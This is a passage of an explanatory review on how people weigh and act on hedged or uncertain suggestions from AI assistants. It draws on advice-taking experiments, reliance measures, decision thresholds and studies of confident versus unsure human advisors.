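# Acting on uncertain AI advice: what advice-taking experiments predict

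## The question and how advice taking is measured

A person tells an AI assistant that leg cramps keep waking them at night, and it replies that a magnesium supplement "might help". AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. Most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, according to usage figures in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) by Jones, Wong and colleagues. Some of the suggestions people receive rest on good evidence, and some are guesses. The person with cramps may buy the supplement, and it is unclear how much the word "might" affects that choice.

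Psychologists have studied advice between people for decades, mostly in experiments where someone makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate and can then revise their own. Since about 2020, many researchers have used an AI system as the advisor. Whether these experiments predict what the person with cramps will do depends first on what they measure.

### Knowledge, wording, belief and action

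The evidence for a suggestion, its wording, the user's belief and the user's action may not match. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures one such mismatch by comparing model confidence, the probability that a language model assigns to its chosen answer, with human confidence, a reader's estimate from the text alone of the chance that the answer is right. In the paper's toy example, a model answers a multiple-choice question whose correct option is A. It picks option C, with a probability of 0.46. The reader sees only a fluent explanation that doesn't convey this uncertainty, and puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

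A speculative recommendation is a suggestion to do something, offered on weak evidence, whether or not its wording makes that clear. A hedge is wording that marks a particular statement as uncertain. If the evidence that magnesium helps with night cramps is weak, "Magnesium might help, but I'm not sure" is a speculative recommendation with a hedge, while "Take magnesium before bed, it stops night cramps" is equally speculative but has no hedge. Omitting the hedge has its own effect because readers take plain statements as confident ones, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out.

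A disclaimer is a general warning attached to every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes, check important information". The same line appears under a correct multiplication and under the magnesium suggestion, so it doesn't help the user decide which to doubt. A hedge can help, but only if it is targeted, meaning that it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. An assistant that writes "possibly" in every sentence gives the user no more guidance than a disclaimer does.

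### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence on advice comes from the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person (the judge) forms a view, receives advice and gives a final answer. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical version with 27 students. For each of 60 pairs of European capitals, the student estimated the distance between them by air and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 7. The screen then showed an estimate from an advisor who had supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 people in an earlier round, and the student gave a second estimate and confidence rating. The five most accurate students won cinema vouchers. A program actually generated the advice by raising or lowering the student's first estimate by 5 to 75 percent, which let the experimenters control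 how far the advice was from the student's opinion.

The first estimate is what makes the design informative. Without it, a final answer close to the advice could mean that the advice persuaded the judge, or that the judge thought so all along. With it, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

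*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163, and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of a possible 13 units, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. In fewer than 5 percent of cases, the judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it, which gives a weight below 0 or above 1. Schultze and colleagues, like most researchers, reset those values to 0 or 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

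Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived a benchmark for how much weight a judge should give advice when both estimates are independent and neither person errs systematically in one direction. The best weight is the judge's error variance (the average squared miss) divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's error variances. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, it is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

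Real judges usually fall short of this. Himmelstein and Budescu report that the mean weight is commonly 0.2 to 0.3, though the mean pooled across many experiments is closer to 0.4. Psychologists call giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies egocentric discounting. But a low weight is a mistake only if the advice is accurate enough to deserve more. If the advisor's error variance is nine times the judge's, the best weight is 0.1, and a judge who moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice gives it too much weight. A guess about magnesium may well be that inaccurate.

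### What an average weight conceals

Suppose 100 people see the same advice and give it a mean weight of 0.3. Each person may have moved 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or 70 may have ignored it and 30 adopted it fully. The difference hardly matters for estimates of the distance between capitals, but it matters for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to follow advice to start a magnesium supplement. If everyone moves 30 percent of the way, it is possible that no one buys the supplement, but if 30 people adopt the advice fully, those 30 buy it.

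Himmelstein and Budescu describe a distribution of individual weights with three peaks, at 0, at 1 and somewhere between, and note that the cases at 0 pull the mean down heavily. On this reading, some apparent egocentric discounting comes from people who did not use the advice at all. Bednarik and Schultze cite four earlier experiments in which judges chose one of the two estimates in close to 50 percent of cases, took the plain average in about 20 percent, and used some other weighting in the rest.

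Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the process in two steps. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Separating the steps can change how a result is interpreted. When they re-analysed an experiment in which people had given more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, they found that the whole difference arose in the first step. More participants adopted the algorithm's number outright, but those who compromised moved no further toward it than toward a person's.

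*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is the widest test of this model so far, applying it to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise is the most common response and full adoption is fairly rare, so the crowd of 70 and 30 is possible but not typical. However, studies differ a great deal, and in some of them more people declined the advice than compromised. Researchers have to publish how many people declined, compromised and adopted, because a mean weight alone cannot show how many adopted the advice.

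Advice with a weight of zero can also have an effect. In the experiment on capitals, students kept their first estimate in about 80 percent of cases when the advice lay closest to it, yet their confidence rose. Soll, Palley and Rader similarly point out in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that advice can change how likely a person thinks each possible answer is without changing their best guess. Someone half inclined to try magnesium who then reads that it might help may become more willing to buy it, even though the formula would show no change in their opinion.

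### Measures for yes-or-no choices

Many AI experiments ask people to choose between two answers, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or whether a headline is true, and these use counts instead of the formula. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers from a reanalysis of ten datasets. In about 21 percent of cases, the AI contradicted the person's first answer and was right, and people then adopted its answer 34 percent of the time. In about 13 percent of cases, the AI contradicted the person and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, this means about 71 switches to a right answer and 26 to a wrong one. The table applies the usual measures to those 1,000 decisions, assuming that people who initially agreed with the AI did not change their minds.

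| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice | About 76% | Most of the matches existed before the advice arrived |
| Switching | Changes from one's own answer to the AI's | About 10% | Whether the change was for the better |
| Overreliance | Acceptance of wrong advice | 20% of wrong advice that contradicted the person | Refusals of good advice |
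| Selective reliance | Acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice | 34 − 20 = 14 points | The overall level of acceptance, and the cost of each error |

Participants kept 80 percent of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected 66 percent of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Much of their apparent vigilance was reluctance to change their answers. Berger and colleagues treat a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong as separate from their general readiness to accept advice, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. This distinction is essential for judging warnings, because a warning that made people reject all advice would eliminate selective reliance as well as overreliance.

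Published overreliance rates also need careful comparison, because researchers count different events. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that an older convention counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the user had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only users who began with the right answer and abandoned it. This stricter count seems better for measuring whether advice changed the user's answer. However, it misses cases where wrong advice confirmed a user's existing error, and an assistant that tends to agree with its users will produce many of these.

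Open-ended advice has no answer key, but researchers can instead compare the advice with what participants write. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans with or without AI help, and the researchers scored the similarity between the AI's text and the submitted plan from 0 to 1. When participants had asked for advice, 53 percent of their plans scored above 0.8, compared with 5 percent when they had declined it. This is good evidence that the advice shaped the plans, but it doesn't show that anyone would carry them out.

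### Trust, intentions and actions

Surveys often ask people whether they trust an AI system, but trust is an attitude and may not predict reliance, which is a behaviour. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but a wish to save time or effort can then lead them to act differently. Asking participants "would you try this?" measures their intention. Trust ratings, intentions and actions are separate outcomes, so a hedge could lower one without changing the others.

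Measured trust and reliance are only loosely linked. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Within the separate groups of participants, the correlation was negative, which makes the overall figure hard to rely on. Reliance also need not follow an assistant's past accuracy. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation. The assistant still persuaded them of its answer 48 percent of the time when they had not been shown the correct answers, and 21 percent of the time when they had seen the correct answer after each conversation.

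Records of real conversations capture behaviour outside the laboratory, but only what the user types next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they mostly don't show private beliefs or later decisions. For example, a user who replies "thanks, I'll try that" may never follow the advice.

### From factual answers to suggestions to act

The main limit on what these experiments can predict is the tasks they use. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, 81.8 percent of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, participants answer numerical or multiple-choice questions, see the opinion of an anonymous stranger they did not choose to consult, and decide within minutes for a small payment. Studies of AI advice share much of this design. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in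 the few studies of reliance on language models, participants mostly judge whether factual statements are true or false, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

The person with cramps asked for the advice and may have had no first estimate for it to shift. They will find out whether it worked weeks later, if ever. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that other personal questions may have no single correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome instead, so following an assistant and missing one's goal would count as overreliance. This comes closer to measuring harmful uptake, which means acting on a wrong or unsafe suggestion and being worse off as a result. But cramps can fade by themselves and a sensible gamble can fail, so single outcomes mislead without a comparison group that did not get the advice.

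The laboratory results are therefore likely to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. If a certain wording makes people less willing to accept a doubtful estimate of the distance between two capitals, it may well make them less willing to accept a doubtful remedy for cramps, but the experiment cannot show how many will buy it. People buy the remedy only if their belief in it passes some threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be and what else they could do about the cramps.

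## What theory says about acting on an uncertain suggestion

Someone who receives an uncertain suggestion has to decide how much to change their opinion, and then whether the new opinion justifies acting. Statisticians and decision theorists have rules for both steps, and neither rule justifies ignoring a suggestion merely because it is uncertain. A participant who follows hedged advice in an experiment may therefore be acting sensibly.

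### How much weight a weak advisor deserves

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its error variance, so someone whose estimates miss by a lot has low precision. Restated in terms of precision, the benchmark for the best weight is:

weight on advice = advisor's precision / (advisor's precision + judge's precision)

Even weak advice can improve an estimate, because the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the judge's and the advisor's precisions. Suppose the judge's error variance is 1 and the advisor's is 4. Their precisions (1/variance) are 1 and 0.25, so the advice deserves a weight of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The combined estimate has a precision of 1.25 and an error variance of 0.8. The advice therefore removes a fifth of the judge's error variance, provided the judge moves only a fifth of the way toward it.

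In practice, the judge has to guess how good the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze worked out the effect of wrong guesses on accuracy, comparing weighting with two simpler strategies, taking the plain average and choosing whichever estimate seems better. Averaging beats ignoring the advice only if the advisor's error variance is less than three times the judge's. For this pair, the average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the judge's own. Weighting beats averaging when the two people differ in ability and the judge has a rough idea of the difference, and it beats choosing in nearly all conditions.

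Their formulas also show that overrating a weak advisor can do much more harm than underrating one. Suppose the judge's error variance is 1 and the advisor's is 4. A judge who thinks the advisor's variance is 12 gives the advice too little weight but still ends with an error variance of 0.88, better than their own estimate. A judge who thinks the advisor's variance is only half their own moves two thirds of the way to the advice and ends at 1.89, or at 4 if they simply adopt the estimate that seems better. A well-written guess from an AI assistant encourages this kind of overrating.

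The formula also assumes that advisors' errors are independent. Advisors who share their errors agree more but are usually less accurate as a group (Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021, *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*). If two AI assistants learned about magnesium from the same web pages, the second one's agreement adds little evidence.

If the person with cramps knows nothing about remedies, their own precision is close to zero and the best weight on the advice is close to 1. They are right to adopt the assistant's guess as their own best guess, but it is still a guess, because they had almost no precision to add to it. Whether they should act on it depends on what happens if it is wrong.

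### When a guess is good enough to act on

Let p be the probability that a suggestion is right. Let B be the benefit of following it if it is right, and H the harm of following it if it is wrong, both compared with not following it. Acting has the higher expected value when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + B/H)

Pauker and Kassirer developed the threshold model for doctors who must decide on treatment without a certain diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) define B as the gain from treating a patient who has the disease and H as the loss from treating one who doesn't. If B is nine times H, the doctor should treat whenever the disease is more than 10 percent likely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it kills quickly,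 with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before starting toxic chemotherapy.

The same rule applies to suggestions from an AI assistant. The table uses invented amounts and assumes that the person would pay $600 to get rid of the cramps. Magnesium costs $30, counting the chance of an upset stomach, and custom insoles cost $200. In the last row, the person has a sudden pain in one calf. A blood clot in a leg vein can feel like a cramp and can kill if it travels to the lungs. Waiting therefore saves a $100 clinic visit if the assistant is right, but may be disastrous if it is wrong.

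| Suggestion | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Act if p is above | Decision at p = 0.2 | Decision at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Magnesium might help" | $570 | $30 | 5% | Buy | Buy |
| "Custom insoles might help" | $400 | $200 | 33% | Don't buy | Buy |
| "It might just be a cramp, so you could wait" | $100 | $99,900 | 99.9% | Don't wait | Don't wait |

Suppose "might" means a probability of 0.2 in every row. For magnesium, the expected benefit is 0.2 × $570, or $114, and the expected harm is 0.8 × $30, or $24. Buying it is reasonable even though the suggestion is probably wrong. For the calf pain, the expected benefit of waiting is $20 and the expected harm is $79,920. Even if the assistant were justifiably 95 percent sure, the person should not wait.

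The harm also depends on who is asking. Someone with kidney disease may not clear extra magnesium from the body, which makes H much larger than $30. An assistant that hasn't been told about the disease can state p correctly and still give that person a dangerous suggestion.

Doctors roughly follow the rule. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose treatment as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. A model that combined expected value with intuitive reactions, including the regret participants expected to feel over a mistake, predicted their choices better than expected value alone. A person who would blame themselves for never trying a remedy may likewise act below the threshold that the dollar amounts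 imply.

### What a misread hedge costs

A misunderstanding can reverse the decision about the insoles. If the assistant's "might" means 0.2 but the person hears 0.5, they buy the insoles expecting an average gain of $100, but they lose $80 on average. A misreading changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the probability the advisor means and the one the listener hears, so this one doesn't change the decisions in the other two rows.

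Such gaps arise easily. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42, according to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Two people could therefore correctly apply the same rule to the same hedge about insoles, and only one would buy them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that language models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, so a reader may also reject a suggestion that the model's own probabilities would have justified.

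The size of the loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. If the assistant had meant 0.3, buying the insoles would have cost the person only $20 on average. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* similarly notes that overreliance is a bigger concern when the person's and the AI's chances of being right are far apart. Simply counting mistaken acceptances gives small and serious errors the same weight.

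A person can often check a suggestion before acting on it. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors use two thresholds. They do nothing below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and investigate in between. Suppose a shop lends out insoles for $20, and the loan shows for certain whether they work. Borrowing beats doing nothing if p × $400 exceeds $20, so if p is above 5 percent. Buying outright beats borrowing only if (1 − p) × $200 is less than $20, so if p is above 90 percent. The person should therefore borrow the insoles whether "might" means 0.2 or 0.5, so a cheap check can make misreading the word harmless.

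### More cautious or more selective

A hedge might reduce the number of wrong suggestions people follow by making them more cautious about everything or by helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on unclear evidence, separates these effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for errors in AI output, and Berger and colleagues built on their work to model advice taking.

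In the model, the hit rate is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Two quantities come from these rates:

discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. The value of c is positive if the person generally tends to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

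In a hypothetical set of 100 suggestions, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Without hedges, a person accepts 48 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. In one case, the assistant hedges every suggestion and the person becomes warier of all of them. In another, it hedges 30 of the wrong suggestions and 10 of the right ones, and the person accepts 90 percent of the unhedged suggestions and 10 percent of the hedged ones.

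| Presentation | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions lost | Selective reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 24 | 12 | 20 points | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Hedge on everything | 12 | 28 | 23 points | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Targeted hedge | 12 | 14 | 47 points | 1.3 | −0.1 |

Both kinds of hedge halve the number of wrong suggestions accepted, so an experimenter who measured only overreliance would rate them equally. But hedging everything makes the person reject 16 more good suggestions, while the targeted hedge makes them reject 2 more. Selective reliance clearly distinguishes the two hedges, but it depends on the person's caution as well as their ability to tell good suggestions from wrong ones. It rises from 20 to 23 points when the person only becomes more cautious, with d′ essentially unchanged.

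Whether caution pays depends on the stakes. If all 100 suggestions have the payoffs of the insoles, hedging everything saves 12 × $200 and forgoes 16 × $400, a net loss of $4,000. The targeted hedge saves the same $2,400 but forgoes only $800, a net gain of $1,600. With the payoffs of magnesium, even the targeted hedge leaves the person worse off, because it saves $360 and forgoes $1,140. The person should have accepted the hedged suggestions, since a quarter of them are right and the threshold is only 5 percent. Even an accurate, well-targeted hedge can do harm if people take it as an instruction to refuse.

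An assistant can hedge selectively only if it has some indication of which of its answers are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones as a separate ability, and notes that improving it usually requires changing the model's design or training. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the assistant is right, is not enough. An assistant that attached "I'm 60 percent sure" to each of the 100 suggestions would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would learn nothing about which 40 to reject.

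### Why people might follow a hedged suggestion anyway

The calculations so far describe how a careful person would respond to a hedge. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could make people respond too little to the hedge, or to something else in the message.

According to the confidence heuristic, a listener takes an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the theory to a 1995 paper by Thomas and McFadyen, who assumed that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. If both assumptions hold, people who want the same outcome can pool their knowledge efficiently without explaining all their evidence. In Pulford and colleagues' example, two friends are choosing a restaurant. The one who has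 heard good reports speaks more firmly, and the other does well to go along. The theory does not cover advisors whose interests differ from the listener's, such as used-car dealers, and the heuristic should matter less where a speaker can demonstrate the answer.

The confidence heuristic implies that people will follow "magnesium might help" less often than "magnesium helps". Its first assumption may fail for a language model, which may write a confident sentence about an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Targeted hedges could make this problem worse for the errors they miss, because plain statements would then seem more certain by contrast. In the invented example, the person accepted 60 percent of wrong suggestions when there were no hedges, but 90 percent of the wrong suggestions that the targeted hedge had missed. If readers noticed and understood a hedge but still followed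 the advice as often as readers of the plain version, that would count against the heuristic.

Anchoring leads to a more pessimistic prediction. When people anchor on a number or option, it pulls their judgment toward it even when they have reason to disregard it. Someone who reads "you could maybe try 400 milligrams, but I'm guessing" may doubt the figure and still settle on a dose near it, because they start from 400 and adjust too little. On this account, a hedge should reduce the pull only slightly, and even a figure the person knows is random should have some effect. If people who saw a figure labelled as random chose the same doses as people who saw no figure, that would be evidence against the account.

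In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, but they were no better at telling when one was. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation acts as a "moving anchor". But an advisor that is right 70 percent of the time deserves some weight, so the shift may be partly reasonable. Benk and Miller also did not test the signs of uncertainty separately from the explanations.

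People may mistake fluency, the ease with which they read or hear a message, for a sign of truth. A language model can write smoothly about a remedy regardless of the evidence for it, and adding "possibly" doesn't make the text harder to read. If fluency drives acceptance, polished advice should persuade people even with a hedge, and an awkwardly worded version with the same content and hedge should persuade them less. Difficult text may also help people. *Confidence and critical thinking are differentially affected by content intelligibility* reports that people performed better with content that was hard to understand, perhaps because they inspected it more closely.

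The remaining account is that listeners generally assume a speaker mentions only what is worth considering. The assistant chose magnesium from hundreds of possible remedies for cramps, so the choice itself seems informative. This inference can be sound. If a remedy picked at random has a 3 percent chance of working, and an advisor is four times as likely to mention a remedy that works as one that doesn't, then a mention raises the odds from 3:97 to 12:97, or 11 percent. That alone takes magnesium past its 5 percent threshold. If the advisor picks remedies without regard to whether they work, the probability stays at 3 percent, but a listener who makes the usual assumption will still raise their estimate.

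The wording of a hedge can add to this effect. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews evidence that such phrases direct attention as well as indicate a probability. "It is possible" draws attention to the outcome happening, and "it is doubtful" to its not happening. Speakers also soften bad news out of politeness, so a doctor may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement. A listener used to this may take an assistant's "possibly" to mean a higher probability than the model assigns.

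A hedge may also change how large a benefit people imagine. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked people which outcomes they connect with a phrase, rather than what percentage it conveys. "Possible" tends to suggest the best outcomes, as the paper's title indicates: *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*. A person who reads that magnesium could possibly help may therefore picture a full night's sleep rather than slightly milder cramps. They would then overestimate B in the expected-value rule even if they understood p correctly.

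If the conversational account is right, a suggestion should influence people less when they learn that the assistant listed every remedy it could find, and not at all when they learn that it picked one at random. "Magnesium might help" should also lead to more purchases than "it's doubtful that magnesium will help", even when both give the same percentage. The account would fail, and anchoring would be favoured, if a remedy that people knew was picked at random influenced them as much as one picked deliberately.

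These mechanisms can operate together, and many results fit several of them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that "I don't know" replies to difficult film questions fell from 44 to 3 percent when people could consult an AI, although its answers were wrong. The answers may have had this effect because they sounded confident, read smoothly, provided an anchor or seemed worth considering because the AI had offered them. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the wording, the smoothness and the apparent reason for the suggestion independently. They also need a group that never sees the suggestion. Without one, they can show that people follow hedged advice less often than plain advice, but not whether the hedged advice still led some people to do something they would not otherwise have considered.

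## Experiments with human advisors who sound confident or unsure

A listener who can't inspect an advisor's evidence can still notice how sure the advisor sounds. *Trust is a two way street* reports that in a 2001 study by the psychologists Sniezek and Van Swol, judges who trusted their advisor more were more likely to take the advice and felt more confident after using it. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that those advisors chose how confident to sound, and that the confident ones tended to be right more often. The advisors also earned rewards when the judge was correct, so they had little reason to bluff. Judges who followed confident advisors were therefore probably using good information. To find out whether confidence persuades people even when it is a poor guide to accuracy, researchers have to control how confident the advisor sounds.

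### Confidence with and without evidence behind it

Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic in conversations where the better-informed person had good reason to sound sure. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture like those police make from a witness's description. On the key trials, one student's picture closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none. The partners could talk for up to two minutes but couldn't see each other's picture. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

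The student with the good picture reported more confidence, 70 against 57 out of 100, and persuaded the partner on 61 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent for the student with the poor picture. In a pilot study, people who saw the poor pictures and worked alone chose the right face only 7 percent of the time, but students with those pictures chose it 60 percent of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

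A second experiment with 82 students replaced the faces with geometric shapes and offered only two options. The better-informed partner now prevailed on 86 percent of trials and the other on 8 percent. The simpler choice accounts for part of this, since people with poor evidence who worked alone picked the right shape about half the time. A third experiment, with 78 students, found similar effects whether partners spoke face to face or typed instant messages, so confidence can persuade people even without tone of voice or eye contact.

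In recordings of the face experiment, many partners asked each other outright how sure they were, and one pair compared percentages and went with the higher one. Pairs also settled on the first answer suggested about two and a half times as often as on a different one. Partners with strong evidence tended to suggest an answer first, so going first may have signaled confidence. An AI assistant that answers a question about cramps nearly always makes the first suggestion, however strong or weak its evidence is. Partners also described their pictures in detail, so some of the persuasion probably came from their arguments.

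Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. As Sah and colleagues describe the design, both advisors predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of 24, but one was 15 percentage points more confident. Where the moderate advisor gave a stock a 65 percent chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80 percent. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and thought that this advisor knew more and had made more correct predictions. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an announcement of experiments of this design by the same psychologists, reported that two thirds of participants would rather hire the overconfident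 advisor.

The students may have had a better reason for their choice than the confidence heuristic suggests. When a stock rises, a forecast of 80 percent looks closer to the truth than one of 65 percent. The overconfident advisor therefore came closer on 18 of the 24 stocks, and only someone who kept a running average would see how much the other six lowered that advisor's overall accuracy. The students also made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake. Their choices show which advisor people would hire after a casual look at the record, but not how far they would follow the advice.

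### When listeners learn the advisor's record

Confidence can make an advisor who turns out to be wrong less credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their first experiment, in which 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony was free of this error, but less credible when it contained the error. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness admitted uncertainty and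 made the error as when the witness was sure and made no error.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, conclude from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy only until they see evidence of how well the two match.

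Credibility ratings don't show whether people act on what an advisor says, so Sah and colleagues measured both. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize. Participants divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound weight ranges, saw a message such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs", and could then revise their estimate. Confident advisors expressed 95 percent confidence on average, and unsure ones 30 percent. For the first five photographs, each advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the correct weight after each photograph.

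The credibility ratings matched the courtroom results. Among advisors who were always wrong, people rated the confident ones as less credible than the unsure ones, with average ratings of 2.2 and 2.8. But confidence made no significant difference to how much weight people gave the advice, which was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

A second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied what participants could learn about the advisor's accuracy. One group received feedback after every photograph and another never received any. The rest could buy feedback on each photograph for one of their tickets in the prize lottery.

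| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unsure advisor | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants gave right and wrong advice almost the same weight, 0.77 and 0.79, because they couldn't tell them apart. They rated a confident, accurate advisor 3.5 for credibility when they couldn't see the advisor's record and 4.4 when they could, but gave the advisor's estimates about the same weight in both cases, 0.89 and 0.84. Someone who saw only the credibility ratings would have wrongly concluded that participants relied less on the advisor when they couldn't see the record.

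People could buy feedback on the advice, but they bought it less often from confident advisors, who most needed checking. Of those with a confident advisor, 35 percent bought any feedback, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one. On average, they bought it for 0.6 and 1.6 of the five photographs, respectively. A statement of doubt can therefore protect people by prompting them to check the advice, as well as by reducing the weight they give it. This matters for a suggestion such as the insoles, where a cheap trial would show whether they help.

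Participants gave the unsure advisors' advice a weight of 0.60 even when they could not verify it, about twice the weight judges commonly give advice in this kind of experiment. Some of this influence was reasonable, because the researchers had told participants that the advisor had seen a full-length photograph, and 30 percent confidence in one of 14 bands is far better than the 7 percent accuracy of a blind guess. But half of the unsure advisors were wrong every time, and participants without feedback had no reason to discount their advice except its low stated confidence.

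### Uncertain advice and unsure advisors

An advisor can express uncertainty about an event or about their own knowledge. Even someone who knows everything about baseball may give uncertain advice, such as "there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win", because nobody can know the result in advance. An unsure advisor may say "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win", which suggests that someone else might know better.

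*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested the difference in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. They received advice on each game, supposedly from a different person each time. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets. The researchers varied the wording of the prediction and, in most studies, whether the advisor sounded sure. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

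The table gives the main wordings and results. They come from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length.

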